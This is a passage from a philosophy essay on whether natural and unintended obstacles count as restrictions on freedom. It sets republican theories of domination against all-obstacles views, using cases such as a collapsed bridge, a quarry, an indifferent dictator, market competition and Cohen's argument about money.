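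This reply is coherent, but it has an awkward consequence, which Schmidt takes from Kramer. If I am free to do anything that nobody would stop me from doing, then I am free to eat the Moon and to jump from the Moon to Jupiter. There is no end to such feats, so everyone, including prisoners, has infinitely many freedoms. Schmidt concedes that infinite sets can sometimes be ranked, so it may still be possible to compare how free people are. But it is hard to see why anyone should want to count these extra freedoms.

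Defenders of Berlin can object that the all-obstacles view seems to make everyone unfree to fly unaided, which is absurd. Berlin says that my inability to fly like an eagle has nothing to do with my freedom. Lawrence Crocker, a defender of positive liberty whom Brookes discusses, is willing to count the inability to do impossible things as unfreedom. He sees no harm in this, because nobody is aiming at perfect freedom and we can ignore the unfreedoms we cannot do anything about. He adds that it is hard to say where the impossible begins, which is a fair point, since blindness that nobody could cure a century ago may be curable now.

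Crocker's answer is good enough for practical purposes, but it still sounds strange to say that I am unfree to fly by flapping my arms, and at least as strange to say that I am free to. Kramer and Schmidt avoid saying either, since they can simply call me unable to fly.

The argument is therefore strong against Berlin and Rawls, but it doesn't establish the full all-obstacles view. Someone can accept its conclusion that natural obstacles take freedoms away and still keep the word "unfree" for obstacles that involve other people. Republicans can also object that the first premise gives one reason freedom matters and ignores another. The woman who crosses her neighbour's bridge every day, only because he allows it, can do everything she wants. If freedom mattered only because of what it let her do and be, she would have nothing to complain about, but republicans think she has a complaint.

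### Whether freedom can be measured without counting natural obstacles

Garnett makes a more technical argument against the view that only other agents can restrict liberty. He claims that people who hold this view cannot make sense of the freedoms they most want to protect.

1. Anyone who wants the state to protect freedom of movement, speech or assembly must be able to say whether people have enough of it.
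2. How much of such a freedom a person has depends on how many particular things she is at liberty to do.
3. This number is finite only if it leaves out things she does not know how to do or lacks the physical control to do.
4. Only a theory on which ignorance and incompetence restrict liberty, whatever caused them, has a good reason to leave these things out.
5. So anyone who wants the state to protect these freedoms should accept such a theory.

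The first premise rests on a distinction between liberty *to* do something and liberty *of* some general kind. If a group may meet for five minutes a year on top of a mountain, its members are at liberty to assemble, but nobody would say that they have freedom of assembly. For that they need a reasonable number of times and places, though not all of them, since two groups cannot occupy the same spot at once. Garnett points out that Rawls does not avoid the problem by replacing a general principle of liberty with a list of basic liberties, because most of those are liberties *of* a general kind. Pettit's requirement that a free person have enough undominated choices does not avoid it either.

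Counting the movements a person is free to make is difficult because any movement can be divided endlessly. If I can raise my arm by twenty centimetres, I can also raise it by ten, or by five, and so on. Carter's solution is to treat space and time as if they came in small units. Garnett replies that Carter's only reason for doing this is that it makes the counting possible. On Garnett's own theory, the count includes only the most precise movements that the agent has the skill to make. If someone described an arm movement down to the path of every subatomic particle, I would fail if I tried to make it, so I am not at liberty to make it.

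A second difficulty is that the same action can be described in many ways. Suppose a man is held in a cell with a combination lock that opens with 7-3-5-1-9-2-8. He is at liberty to press those keys in that order, since nothing stops him. But he doesn't know the combination, so it would be odd to say that he is at liberty to open the door. Carter thinks that redescribing an action does not create a new liberty, so he seems forced to say either that the captors have failed to lock the man in or that the man is not at liberty to press the keys. We could avoid this by counting a separate liberty for each description, but then the total could become infinite again, because any action has endless true descriptions. For example, a footballer's winning goal might also be the only thing he did at the exact moment an asteroid hit Alpha Centauri. Garnett excludes this description because the footballer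 knows nothing about the asteroid and so could not succeed if he tried to do what it describes.

Consequences raise the same problem. A man who pulls a trigger may kill an archduke and start a world war, with effects that continue long after his own death. Carter counts only the consequences that people can foresee. Garnett agrees, but he thinks Carter cannot consistently give this answer, because elsewhere Carter treats ignorance as a restriction on liberty only when other people are responsible for it.

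Competence is a matter of degree, though, which complicates Garnett's solution. It is unclear whether a darts player who hits the bull's-eye four times in ten is at liberty to hit it. Schmidt's definition requires a "sufficiently high" probability, so somebody has to choose a cut-off, and this choice looks a little like Carter's choice of unit. Still, the cut-off applies to a real fact about what the agent can do, whereas nothing about space suggests that it comes in units of a particular size. Garnett therefore seems to have the stronger argument.

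There is a further problem if inabilities count as unfreedoms. Steiner, Carter and Kramer do not measure overall freedom by freedoms alone. They use some version of the formula

$$\frac{F}{F+U}$$

where F stands for a person's freedoms and U for her unfreedoms. If she had 900 freedoms and 100 unfreedoms, she would score 0.9. They want unfreedoms in the formula because new technology can add to both totals. Since the invention of nuclear power, people have had a new way to generate electricity, but the law also prevents them from building reactors in their back gardens, which nobody was stopping them from doing before. Now suppose that every inability counts as an unfreedom. U becomes infinite for everybody, and a president and a prisoner both score zero. As Brookes reports, Kramer rejects the all-obstacles view partly for this reason and says that it would make freedom impossible to measure.

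Garnett drops unfreedoms (U) from the formula and counts only freedoms (F). This solves the problem, since a finite agent's freedoms are finite even if her unfreedoms are not. But it also shows that the argument doesn't need the claim that natural obstacles make people unfree. To keep the count finite, a theorist has to say only that people are not *free* to do what they lack the skill or knowledge to do. Kramer says this about skill, and Pettit's later definition of an option covers both skill and knowledge. Garnett's argument is therefore strong against a theory on which people are free to do whatever nobody prevents them from doing, but republicans who follow Pettit's later work already accept that freedom also requires skill and knowledge.

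### Two people who cannot walk

It may help to apply these theories to two cases. Irene cannot walk because of an illness, and Adam cannot walk because a man attacked him. A new cure would work for both, but on Monday their town has no doses. By Friday the hospital has two to spare. Its managers know about both patients and could treat them at almost no cost, but they refuse.

| Theory | On Monday | On Friday, after the refusal |
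|---|---|---|
| Sen, Van Parijs, Garnett | Both are unfree to walk | Both are still unfree |
| Kramer | Adam is unfree; Irene is merely unable | No change |
| Schmidt | Adam is unfree; Irene is merely unable | Both are unfree |
| Huseynli | Adam is unfree; Irene is free to walk | No change, if a refusal is not an action |
| Pettit | Adam is unfree; Irene is neither free nor unfree | Both are unfree, if nobody could make the hospital treat them |

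On the all-obstacles view, the refusal is wrong but doesn't make either patient unfree, because both were unfree already. Some readers will think this misses something, since on Friday Irene has a complaint against the managers that she did not have on Monday. An all-obstacles theorist can agree that she has this new complaint but say that it concerns the managers' blame rather than her freedom.

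Schmidt explains that Kramer gives the same verdict on Friday as on Monday because Kramer's account counts what people do, not what they fail to do. Kramer could say that Irene was unfree to walk if a guard threw her out of the pharmacy as she reached for the cure, but if someone simply refuses to give it to her, she is merely unable to walk. Schmidt objects with the case of a boy trapped by a fallen rock in a cave beside a busy street. Passersby can see and hear him, and they know that they could release him by stepping on a button, but nobody does, and he stays trapped for weeks. Schmidt thinks that these people make the boy unfree, and most readers will probably agree.

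There is a reason for Kramer's view, however. If every failure to help counted, nearly all my inabilities would become unfreedoms, because society could give me almost any ability if it spent enough. I would be unfree to live in a golden castle, because other people could pool their resources and build me one. Schmidt avoids this result by asking how freedom, understood as ability, would be distributed if people behaved differently. Roughly, an obstacle makes a person unfree only if someone could foreseeably have produced a better distribution, without unreasonable sacrifice, by removing the obstacle or not putting it there. Building my castle would take too many abilities away from other people. Curing Irene would require almost no sacrifice, so the managers make her unfree. They would not do so if they had no way of knowing about her. Similarly, Schmidt says that a driver who passes a blocked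 cave in a vehicle that could move the boulder does not make the person trapped inside unfree if the driver has no reason to think anyone is there.

Oddly, Irene's unfreedom depends on the price of the drug. If a dose cost as much as a golden castle, she would be merely unable to walk, although her legs would be no different. Schmidt also accepts that an imprisoned terrorist may not be unfree if he would otherwise have abducted many people. He accepts these results because he treats freedom and unfreedom differently. Irene is not free to walk on either day because she cannot walk, but whether she is unfree to walk is partly a moral question about what other people ought to have done. Huseynli classes Schmidt's 2016 article as a version of the responsibility view, on which an obstacle makes a person unfree when some agent is morally responsible for its presence. In the thesis, Schmidt resists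 the label because his account refers to distributions of freedom and not to responsibility, but the two accounts will usually give the same result.

In Huseynli's own theory, people are free to do something unless the actions of others prevent them. Irene is therefore free to walk on Monday even though she cannot stand up, which is the hardest verdict on Monday to accept. Kristján Kristjánsson likewise says that a man with a broken leg is free to run, and that a law against running would make him unfree as well as unable to do so.

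Pettit would probably treat the refusal as interference. His 1997 book gives the example of a pharmacist who refuses, for no good reason, to sell a medicine that someone urgently needs. But on a republican view, the patients' position may change before anyone refuses them treatment. If no law obliges the hospital to hand over the doses once they arrive, its managers can decide whether Irene and Adam walk. The patients then depend on the managers' will, even if the managers turn out to be generous.

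Adam's attacker clearly owes him something, perhaps the cost of the cure, and nobody owes Irene anything on those grounds. An all-obstacles theorist can accept this and still use the two cases in a further argument for the view.

1. The source of an obstacle often affects who has a duty to remove it.
2. Who has a duty to remove an obstacle is a different question from whether the obstacle makes someone unfree.
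3. The difference in duties is enough to explain why the source seems to matter so much.
4. So we have no need to say that Adam is unfree and Irene is not.

Brookes argues for keeping these questions apart. Discussing a similar pair of cases, Crocker says that a law forcing an innocent person to wear a blindfold would be a blot on social liberty, and that leaving a blind person untreated is "equally a blot" when a moderate sum would cure her.

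The philosopher Stanley Benn would deny the second premise. He thinks we talk about freedom mainly to express grievances and demand justifications, and that demanding a justification is pointless unless somebody could have made things otherwise. If so, there is no point in calling Irene unfree on Monday, because nobody could have made things otherwise for her. Garnett grants that people use the word in this way but says Benn has not shown that they use it only in this way. Garnett seems right, since somebody who recovers from a long illness may say she is free to travel again without withdrawing an accusation.

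The third premise is weaker. It may explain why Adam's case seems different from Irene's, since both of them face an obstacle and the only question is who should remove it. But it cannot explain what republicans say about the neighbour who owns the bridge and leaves it standing. Nothing blocks the woman's way across, so there is no obstacle that anyone could have a duty to remove. If the neighbour's power makes her unfree, it must do so for a reason the argument doesn't cover. The argument works against someone like Berlin, who thinks unfreedom consists of obstacles that people have put in the way, but it doesn't address the main republican claim.

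### Whether the disagreement is only about words

Republicans can reply that they care about Irene's ability to walk as much as Sen does, but would rather call it capability than freedom. If Pettit and Sen would both vote to pay for the cure, perhaps they disagree only about what to call that ability.

Huseynli argues that "freedom" and "ability" should keep separate meanings. "Ability" already covers what a person can do, so if "freedom" meant the same thing, we would have two words for one idea and none for being unhindered by other people. English has no special word for being unable to climb a mountain because of a fear of heights, but it has "unfree" for being unable to climb because somebody stops you. Huseynli infers that speakers have a reason to pick out that kind of inability. Kristjánsson says that using "unfree" for every inability would be like calling both cars and bicycles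 "cars". Garnett answers that it would be more like using "car" for both sports cars and family cars, since obstacles that people create are one kind of obstacle, and we can still call them that when the difference matters.

Neither side can settle the dispute by appealing to usage. As Garnett points out, John Locke and David Hume both defined liberty as a power to act or not to act, and few people outside philosophy would say that a man born without legs is at liberty to dance. But people do call prisoners unfree, and they seldom say the same of patients.

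We can find out whether the two sides disagree about anything more than the word "freedom" by no longer using it. Suppose both sides talk only about *ability*, meaning what a person can do, and *independence*, meaning not being subject to another's will. They can then agree on everything about Irene on Monday: she has lost an ability but none of her independence, this is bad for her, and somebody should help if they can. To this extent the dispute is verbal, and Pettit's later concession about natural obstacles has made it more so.

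The disagreement is only partly verbal, however. Suppose that the cure lasts only a month, and that a doctor gives Irene a new dose each month because the doctor likes her. The doctor could stop at any time. As long as the next dose is close to certain, Irene can walk. Schmidt, who rejects the republican claim that an unused power can make someone unfree, would say that she is free to walk. Pettit would say that she depends on the doctor's permission to walk. They disagree about whether Irene has lost anything worth caring about even though she can walk, and they would still disagree about this without the word "freedom".

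This dispute is about unused power, though, not illness. On the all-obstacles view, the source of an obstacle doesn't matter, but a power need not be used to count as an obstacle. So a person could consistently hold that Irene was unfree on Monday because of her illness and is unfree now because of the doctor's discretion, although Schmidt does not hold this. A republican who rejects the combination has to explain why the loss caused by illness should not count as unfreedom, and the argument from economy shows only that excluding it is convenient.

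The label can also matter because some political theories give liberty more weight than other goods. Rawls, for instance, gives the basic liberties priority over economic gains. Under such a rule, officials would treat a cure for Irene as more urgent if they classified it as protecting her liberty than if they classified it as raising her liberty's worth. Republicans could avoid this by giving capability the same urgency as non-domination, which would leave only a dispute about the name. Pettit does not clearly do so, since Irene could pass his eyeball test without being able to walk. He and Sen may therefore agree that she should have the cure but disagree about what a government should give up to provide it.

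## Obstacles that people cause without intending them

People cause many obstacles unintentionally, while trying to do something else. These obstacles fall between a flood, which nobody causes, and the act of a man who chooses to saw through a bridge. Suppose a quarry upstream of the woman's footbridge digs gravel out of the riverbed. Over several years the digging changes the current, which washes away the ground around the bridge's posts. Nobody at the quarry realises this. One morning the bridge collapses, and the woman is as stuck as she was after the flood.

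Philosophers have proposed four main tests for whether a person who causes an obstacle, such as the quarry's owner, has made someone else unfree: intention, knowledge or negligence, moral responsibility, and human causation of any kind.

### Four tests and a quarry

Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees argue in "Counterfactual Success and Negative Freedom" (2007) that an account of freedom should refer to what other people intend. On the intention test, which is the narrowest, an obstacle makes a person unfree only if somebody meant to hinder her. The quarry's owner has therefore not made the woman unfree, because he only meant to sell gravel, whereas the neighbour who sawed through the posts meant to keep her at home. The test is attractive because people constantly get in one another's way. If I take the last seat on a bus, nobody else can sit in it, but it would be odd to say I have taken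 away the freedom of everyone who has to stand.

Pettit defines interference as something an agent does knowingly or at least culpably, which is a weaker requirement than intention. His verdict on the quarry therefore depends on why the owner didn't know about the damage. If no engineer could have predicted it, the owner has not interfered with anyone. But if a routine survey would have revealed it and he skipped the survey to save money, he has interfered with the woman, even though he never thought about her.

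On the responsibility view, the woman is unfree if some agent is morally responsible for the gap in front of her. Miller (1983), in *Constraints on freedom*, discusses a man shut in a room he cannot open from the inside. If the wind blew the door shut, he is so far unlucky but not unfree. If somebody pushed it shut without checking that the room was empty, she has made him unfree, because she ought to have checked. Kristjánsson (1996), in *Social freedom*, defends a broader version, on which someone is responsible for an obstacle if we can reasonably ask her to justify leaving it there. She may have a good justification, so she can be responsible without being to blame.

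The responsibility view usually leads to the same conclusion as Pettit's about the quarry, but it also applies to people who had no part in the collapse. If the county has a duty to replace fallen bridges and neglects to do so, the woman becomes unfree, whether the quarry or a storm brought the bridge down.

Hillel Steiner and Ian Carter ask only whether other people caused the obstacle. Garnett (2022), in *Prevention, Coercion, and Two Concepts of Negative Liberty*, places them in a tradition going back to Hobbes, in which a person's freedom depends on which movements nothing physically prevents her from making. Theorists in this tradition commonly count only prevention by other people, because they regard political freedom as a social matter. On the causation test, the woman is unfree even if nobody could have foreseen what the digging would do.

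The table gives each test's answer to the question of whether the woman is unfree.

| Test | Nobody could have foreseen the damage | The owner skipped a routine survey | The owner knew and kept digging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | No | No | No |
| Knowledge or culpable negligence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Moral responsibility | No, unless someone ought to replace the bridge and doesn't | Yes | Yes |
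| Any human causation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The causation test fits the woman's position, since she is equally stuck whatever the owner knew. But it counts far more obstacles as sources of unfreedom than most people would expect. If farmers drained a marsh two hundred years ago and the river has flooded in wet springs ever since, those floods are partly the farmers' doing, and the woman is unfree whenever one strands her. If the marsh had dried out by itself, the same floods would make her unable to cross but not unfree. A defender of the test can accept this, but it is then hard to see why the distinction matters, since the farmers are long dead and knew nothing about the floods.

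Defining unfreedom as physical prevention also seems to leave out threats. As Garnett notes, Steiner held in 1974 that threats take away no liberty, because the victim can still refuse and suffer the penalty. On that view, a quarry could make the woman unfree by accident, but a gunman who ordered her to stay at home would not make her unfree. Carter and Kramer can reply, as with the debtor who fears prison, that the threat removes a combination of options, but Garnett thinks this covers most but not all coercion. He concludes that a free person must be both unprevented from acting and uncoerced when she acts, and that neither condition guarantees the other.

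If Garnett is right, that would explain why intention seems to matter much more in some cases than in others. After the collapse, the woman walks two miles to the next bridge, and nobody is making her. If the neighbour had threatened to shoot her at the ford, she might take the same walk, but under coercion. It is easy to prevent somebody from doing something without meaning to, but hard to coerce them without meaning to. Intention may therefore be a reasonable test for coercion but a poor one for prevention.

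### The indifferent dictator

The table's last column contains the hardest case for the intention test, because the owner knows what he is doing to the woman and continues. In "Freedom under an Indifferent Dictator" (2017), Frank Hindriks examines a political version, asking whether a ruler who restricts people without caring about their choices makes them unfree. Its subtitle, "Intentionality and Responsibility", names the two tests in question.

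To see the argument against the intention test, suppose that a dictator diverts the country's rivers to feed his palace fountains. Farms dry up, ferries stop running, and people in whole districts can no longer travel or trade as they used to. His engineers told him this would happen, and he didn't mind, though he didn't want it to.

1. The dictator's project stops his subjects from doing many things they could do before.
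2. He does not intend to stop them. Their losses are neither his goal nor a means to it.
3. On the intention test, an obstacle makes people unfree only if somebody intends to hinder them.
4. So, on the intention test, he has not made his subjects unfree.
5. But he has made them unfree.
6. So the intention test is mistaken.

A defender of the intention test might question the second premise, because dictators mostly rule by giving orders. If this dictator banned travel at night so that carts would not wake him, he would intend to keep people off the roads, however little he cared about them, because that would be his means of getting some sleep. The test therefore gives the right answer about bans even when the person who issues them is indifferent. The case of the rivers is different because the dictator gains nothing from the ferries standing idle, and his fountains would work just as well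 if everyone found another way to travel.

Someone could still say that a person intends whatever he knowingly brings about, and many people do talk like this, at least about harm. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who starts a programme after hearing that it will harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care about the environment and just wants to make money. 82 per cent of those who read this story said he harmed the environment intentionally. Other people read a version in which the programme would help the environment and the chairman cared just as little. Of these, 77 per cent said he did not help it intentionally.

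The chairman closely resembles the indifferent dictator, and most people would presumably say that the dictator hindered his subjects intentionally too. But this doesn't make intention an independent test of which obstacles make people unfree. If foreseeing an effect is enough for intending it, the test depends only on what the agent knew. If people call a side effect intentional partly because they disapprove of it, as the difference between the two stories suggests, we have to decide whether the dictator did wrong before we can apply the test.

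The remaining option is to deny the fifth premise and say that the dictator has made his subjects' lives worse without making them less free. This is consistent, but it means that his subjects would become unfree if he diverted the rivers to spite them, and free again if he forgot his motive and kept the fountains for their looks. Most readers will find that harder to believe than the premise. So it seems that an agent can make people unfree without intending to hinder them.

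The dictator knows about the damage, is responsible for it and causes it, so the case doesn't help us choose among the other tests. Republicans also have a complaint about him that none of the tests covers. He could divert the rivers whenever he liked, so he dominated his subjects before he thought of building fountains, and his lack of interest in his subjects gave them no control over what he did. Machines that obstruct people as a side effect would raise the same question about intention, and also the question of whether they are agents at all.

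### Whether a market is like the weather

In *Freedom in the market*, Pettit (2006) argues that republican freedom places important constraints on property, exchange and regulation, but he does not think that a property system dominates people simply by leaving some of them with little. The pattern of ownership may result from countless sales, gifts and inheritances without anyone having intended the overall pattern. Pettit says that such a pattern is akin to a natural environment. It may limit what people can do with their freedom, and they may have reason to complain about it, but it is not itself a source of domination.

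As Eric MacGilvray explains in *Republican Freedom* (2022), republicans traditionally held that nobody who took part in markets or depended on them could enjoy republican freedom, whereas Pettit thinks that markets pose no direct threat to it because they impose no alien will.

Pettit's comparison is plausible for some market outcomes. If a thousand families move to the coast and house prices there double, a fisherman's son may no longer be able to afford to live in his own village. It would be strange for him to say that any one of those families had interfered with him, because no single family could have kept prices down by staying away.

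The comparison with natural limits is less plausible for the rules under which people buy and sell. In an essay for openDemocracy, Pettit rejects the libertarian picture of ownership as a natural relationship that the law merely protects. He says that on the republican picture, ownership presupposes law, even if only the rudimentary law of informal custom. Owning a field takes more than the ability to keep others off it. If property depends on law, somebody can usually change the rules, unlike a natural obstacle such as a mountain range.

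Pettit could reply that legislators may design the law of contract without designing the distribution of wealth that results. That is true when they first pass the law, but after fifty years they can see the results. If they then keep the law as it is, they do so knowingly, like a quarry owner who carries on digging after receiving an engineer's report. By Pettit's own test of knowledge or culpable negligence, the legislature seems to interfere, unless it has no better option. He can still deny that it dominates anyone if citizens control it. But this defence depends on democracy, and the comparison with nature adds nothing to it. In a country without democratic control, the property system would have the same unplanned origins, but people would not have this reason to regard it as harmless.

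In *Liberty, Nondomination, Markets* (2019), Paul Sagar makes the broader objection that markets constantly expose nearly everyone to possible arbitrary interference, so on a republican view most people alive today are in the position of slaves. Since this is hard to believe, he concludes that we should be sceptical of the republican account of freedom, and not just of Pettit's relaxed attitude to markets. He credits the beginnings of the argument to Gerald Gaus, who made a similar point about security. If a mere capacity to interfere makes people unfree, then anyone within range of a potential aggressor's nuclear missiles is unfree.

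One of Sagar's examples involves competition from a Taiwanese company. Suppose the company sells chairs for half of what a British factory charges, and the factory closes. The company probably didn't want to hurt the British workers, but its managers knew that lower prices would take customers away from other firms. In 1997 Pettit excluded cases like this by saying that I don't interfere with you if I merely happen to compete with you for scarce goods. But companies compete deliberately, and if knowingly worsening somebody's options is enough for interference, it is hard to see why undercutting a rival doesn't qualify.

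The natural answer is that the factory was never entitled to its customers, who were free to buy chairs elsewhere. The Taiwanese company only gave them another place to go. This seems right, but it adds a condition about entitlement to a definition that Pettit wanted to keep free of moral judgements. The definition covers ordinary competition without this condition, but adding it means we have to know what people have a right to before we can tell who has interfered with them.

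Sagar adds that the company is not the only agent involved. Courts, trade bodies and governments have to make and enforce many decisions before firms in different countries can compete, and he thinks that Pettit misses this by treating the market as a series of exchanges between two parties. He also points out that industrial decline affects people differently from country to country, depending on how their governments respond. Two miners may lose the same job to the same change in world prices, but only one may live in a town with retraining schemes. The other miner's options next year depend partly on a decision that politicians have made.

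These points weaken the comparison with nature, but they don't show that nearly everyone is in a slave's position. A master can do more or less what he likes to his slave, while a firm with many competitors has much less discretion, because it will lose customers if it charges too much and staff if it pays too little. Republicans judge whether someone is a free person by basic liberties, which include trading and changing jobs but not having customers. Sagar's conclusion is more convincing where a single company employs most of a town and can close its plant at will, but most republicans would agree that such a company dominates people.

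Sagar thinks that republicans who keep the comparison with nature are likely to reach conclusions they don't want. Friedrich Hayek, the economist and defender of free markets, had an idea of freedom very close to Pettit's, and he concluded that markets do not restrict freedom, since nobody intends their outcomes. He therefore wanted large markets and a small state. Republicans who want the state to do more than Hayek did can say, as Pettit does, that markets often create domination, but this argument doesn't apply to market outcomes that leave people poor without leaving them in anybody's power.

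### Lacking money and lacking strength

The philosopher G. A. Cohen gives a different reason to doubt that poverty is like a natural limit. In "Freedom and Money", he argues against writers, including Berlin and Rawls, who think that poverty lowers only the worth of a person's liberty. Cohen imagines a healthy woman who wants to visit her sister in another city but is too poor to buy a train ticket. She is able to walk to the station and sit down in a carriage, but she will not get to her sister's house because somebody will stop her at the barrier or put her off the train.

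Put into steps, the argument looks like this.

1. A person without money cannot use most goods and services unless their owners choose to let her.
2. If she tries to use them anyway, the owners or the police will stop her.
3. When other people stop someone from doing what she is otherwise able to do, they interfere with her.
4. Money removes this interference, because the owner will let her through if she pays.
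5. So a lack of money makes her liable to interference, which is a lack of freedom even on Berlin's definition.

Cohen compares money to a permit. He imagines a society without money in which the state owns everything and issues tickets that list what each person may do. If a woman's ticket doesn't mention a train journey, officials will stop her from making it, and everybody would agree that she was not free to go. Money is more flexible, since she can spend it on a journey or a coat, but she needs it for the same reason, to stop other people from getting in her way.

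The argument also applies to the river example. Suppose that after the collapse a company builds a new bridge with a tollgate, and the woman cannot afford the toll. Unlike someone too ill to walk, she is strong enough to cross, but the gatekeeper stops her. Sagar makes a similar point about flying, which requires a ticket, a passport and a visa. States issue the passports and visas and enforce property rights over the tickets, so officials would turn back even someone who simply cannot afford the flight.

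Defenders of property sometimes answer that stopping a trespasser doesn't reduce her freedom, because she had no right to be there. Cohen replies that on this definition a murderer imprisoned after a fair trial would not be unfree. Pettit cannot use the defenders' answer, since he agrees that justified interference is still interference.

Cohen's argument also undermines the idea that poverty cannot make people unfree because nobody intended it. Even if nobody intended this woman to be poor, the gatekeeper intends to stop her, and so does the company that told him to stop anyone who hadn't paid. She is therefore unfree to cross even if only intended obstacles make people unfree. The unplanned history of the property system explains only why she has no money when she reaches the gate.

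The argument does not show that everyone who owns something the poor want dominates them. A republican can accept that the gatekeeper interferes with the woman and ask who controls the rules he enforces. If she shares control of them equally with the other citizens, Pettit will say that the rules impose no alien will on her, although that reply has all the difficulties of his view of fair laws. Cohen's argument also does not apply to every kind of poverty. If there is no bridge because nobody in the valley has the timber to build one, nobody is preventing the woman from crossing.

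### Structures and the people who hold power in them

If Cohen's gatekeeper resigned, the woman would face another one. Some philosophers therefore think that republicans focus too much on individuals who can interfere and too little on the arrangements that give them that power.

*Does a Mugger Dominate?* (Gädeke 2020) begins with a mugger who points a gun at you in a park and demands your valuables. Many republicans, including Pettit, are inclined to say that he dominates you, since you are at his mercy. Gädeke thinks this verdict comes from a misleading, purely "interactional" account, which looks only at the two people in the park. In her view, an ability to interfere at will amounts to domination only if it rests on a lasting asymmetry of power that social structures create. The mugger has power over you only because of the circumstances of that moment, whereas a husband whose country's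 law lets him decide where his wife lives has power over her at every moment, even if he is the weaker of the two.

Almost anyone on a crowded platform could push a stranger in front of a train. Gädeke's account lets republicans avoid the absurd conclusion that everybody there dominates everybody else, because nobody there holds a superior position. The account also distinguishes Simpson's young Dalit at the well from the generals whom Simpson thought equally exposed. Gädeke can attribute the difference to caste, since the villagers who could attack the young man belong to groups that have long ranked above his, while a general's soldiers do not rank above him.

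A drawback of Gädeke's account is that a mugger with a gun to your head does not dominate you. Pettit can avoid this problem by treating the mugging as a brief and fragile kind of domination, since he allows domination to vary in strength. The disagreement about muggers may then be about whether to call the weakest cases domination. But Gädeke's account still shows that a person can be vulnerable because of a position she did not choose and that nobody assigned to her in particular, which a list of each person's abilities would miss.

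Other theorists go further and describe domination without a particular dominator. Alex Gourevitch, a political theorist who has studied the nineteenth-century American labour movement, argues that workers without property had to sell their labour to some employer, even when they could choose which one. Being outside any single owner's power doesn't help a worker much if the owners as a class leave her no alternative.

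Pettit replies that structures enable domination while agents, here the husbands and employers, carry it out. This fits his basic idea that an unfree person is subject to somebody else's will, since a distribution of property has no will. It also keeps the concept of domination from becoming too broad. If a structure in which nobody held power could dominate people, republicans would need a new reason to deny that a natural obstacle such as a river could dominate them too.

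We can test the reply with two cases. Suppose first that every husband in the country with the sexist law became kind and fair-minded, but the law stayed the same. Their wives would be no freer than Ibsen's Nora, so the structure matters whatever the husbands are like. Now suppose instead that all the husbands emigrated for good and lost any means of giving orders. The law would remain, but nobody could exercise the power it confers, and it would be strange to call the women dominated. It seems, then, that domination of this kind requires both a structure that confers power and an agent who holds it.

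This supports Pettit on the narrow question of what does the dominating, but the remedy doesn't lie with individuals, since only a change in the law will free the wives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination allows that people can have reason to resent institutions that dominate them or make domination possible, as well as the dominators. A republican can accept this about institutions that make domination possible without thinking that institutions have wills of their own.

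Agents may also benefit from a structure without doing anything. Suppose the quarry employs half the town, and the council never inspects it because councillors fear the town might lose the jobs. The owner has made no threats and may not know that they are afraid. In *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, Abizadeh (2025) defends the view that some agents have structural power. This view conflicts with the intuitions that agents have power only through what they do intentionally and only by helping to cause an outcome. The political theorist Brian Barry, whom Abizadeh discusses, objects that we should not credit people with power merely because things turn out as they wish without their intervention.

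Barry's caution seems right for an owner who is simply lucky, just as people who like warm weather have no power over the sun when it shines. But the councillors, unlike the sun, adjust what they do to what they think the owner wants. If he found this out, he could get almost anything from them by letting his wishes be known. Until then, he could gain power over the town but may not yet have it, since Pettit holds that a dominating agent must know that it can interfere. Meanwhile, the woman downstream gets no inspection, and there may be nobody she could sensibly accuse of dominating her.

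### Whether the line between agents and nature is sharp

Any sharp line between agents and nature depends on a test that gives the wrong answer in important cases. A test of causation is fairly sharp, but it classes the floods from a marsh drained two centuries ago with the neighbour with the saw. Testing for intention is about as sharp and classes the indifferent dictator with the weather. If republicans tested for knowledge alone and left out negligence, the quarry's owner could avoid interfering with anyone by refusing to read his engineers' reports, and a firm that knowingly undercut a rival would still count as interfering.

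Sagar uses a series of cases to show how hard it is to draw the line. If a storm floods my house, it may disrupt my life and my dealings with other people, but we would not usually treat it as socially relevant interference. If you run a hose into my basement and turn on the tap, you clearly do interfere in that sense, though Sagar thinks "vandalism" may describe this better than "loss of freedom". People disagree about a third case, in which my house floods because the state never collected the taxes it needed to repair the levee. Sagar doubts that either side must be wrong about the facts. They may agree about how high the water rose and who knew about the levee, but still disagree about what the state ought to have done.

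Treating the line as a matter of degree is sensible, since negligence comes in degrees, but it doesn't remove the need for a theory of responsibility. On this approach, the flood would more closely resemble interference if the damage was more likely or would have cost less to prevent. The quarry's owner plainly should have paid for a survey that cost a day's profit, but he may not have had to pay for one that would have bankrupted him. To place the cases in between, we need a view about how much people must give up to keep others' options open, and a theory of responsibility has to include that view.

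In *Republican Freedom*, MacGilvray argues that the distinction between intentional and unintentional constraints stops mattering once we think of freedom as belonging to persons rather than actions. He asks instead whether a constraint makes people less fit to be held responsible for what they do, and whether human beings have the power to remove it. On this approach, a preventable flood might reduce a person's freedom even if no one caused it. But the second test also depends on an unstated judgement about how much effort and expense is reasonable. Human beings could move whole towns to higher ground, but few people think that everyone who lives on a flood plain is unfree until they do.

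The line between imposed unfreedom and natural limits therefore seems to depend on a prior theory of responsibility. This is no problem for Miller or Kristjánsson, who make responsibility the test. It is more awkward for Pettit, who wants to say whether someone has suffered interference before asking whether anybody acted wrongly. His test covers culpable ignorance, which we cannot identify without deciding what the agent ought to have found out.

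He could reply that a community's accepted standards of care, such as the ones its courts apply, can settle this without appealing to moral truth. An observer could then describe the quarry's owner as negligent by local standards without endorsing those standards. But then the woman's freedom depends on what her society expects of quarries. In a country that requires no surveys, the same owner could dig up the same riverbed and bring down the same bridge without interfering with her, though a later collapse would make someone unfree if the country had adopted stricter standards by then. Pettit already lets the list of basic liberties vary from one society to another, so perhaps he could accept this, but it lets a careless society easily claim that its citizens suffer little interference.

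Domination depends less on these standards than interference does, because it concerns what an agent is able to do. Suppose the bridge is still standing and an engineer writes to tell the quarry's owner that his digging is weakening it. Before he reads the letter, he has the means to destroy the bridge but does not know it, so on Pettit's account he has no power over the woman's crossing. Once he has read it, he can decide whether she will have a bridge next year, and if nobody can make him stop digging, he dominates her in that choice, whatever a court would count as negligence. But if he leaves the letter unopened because he guesses what is in it, republicans must again say what he ought to have known in order to decide whether he already has the power.

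## Whether subjection to a will is worse than exposure to an equal risk

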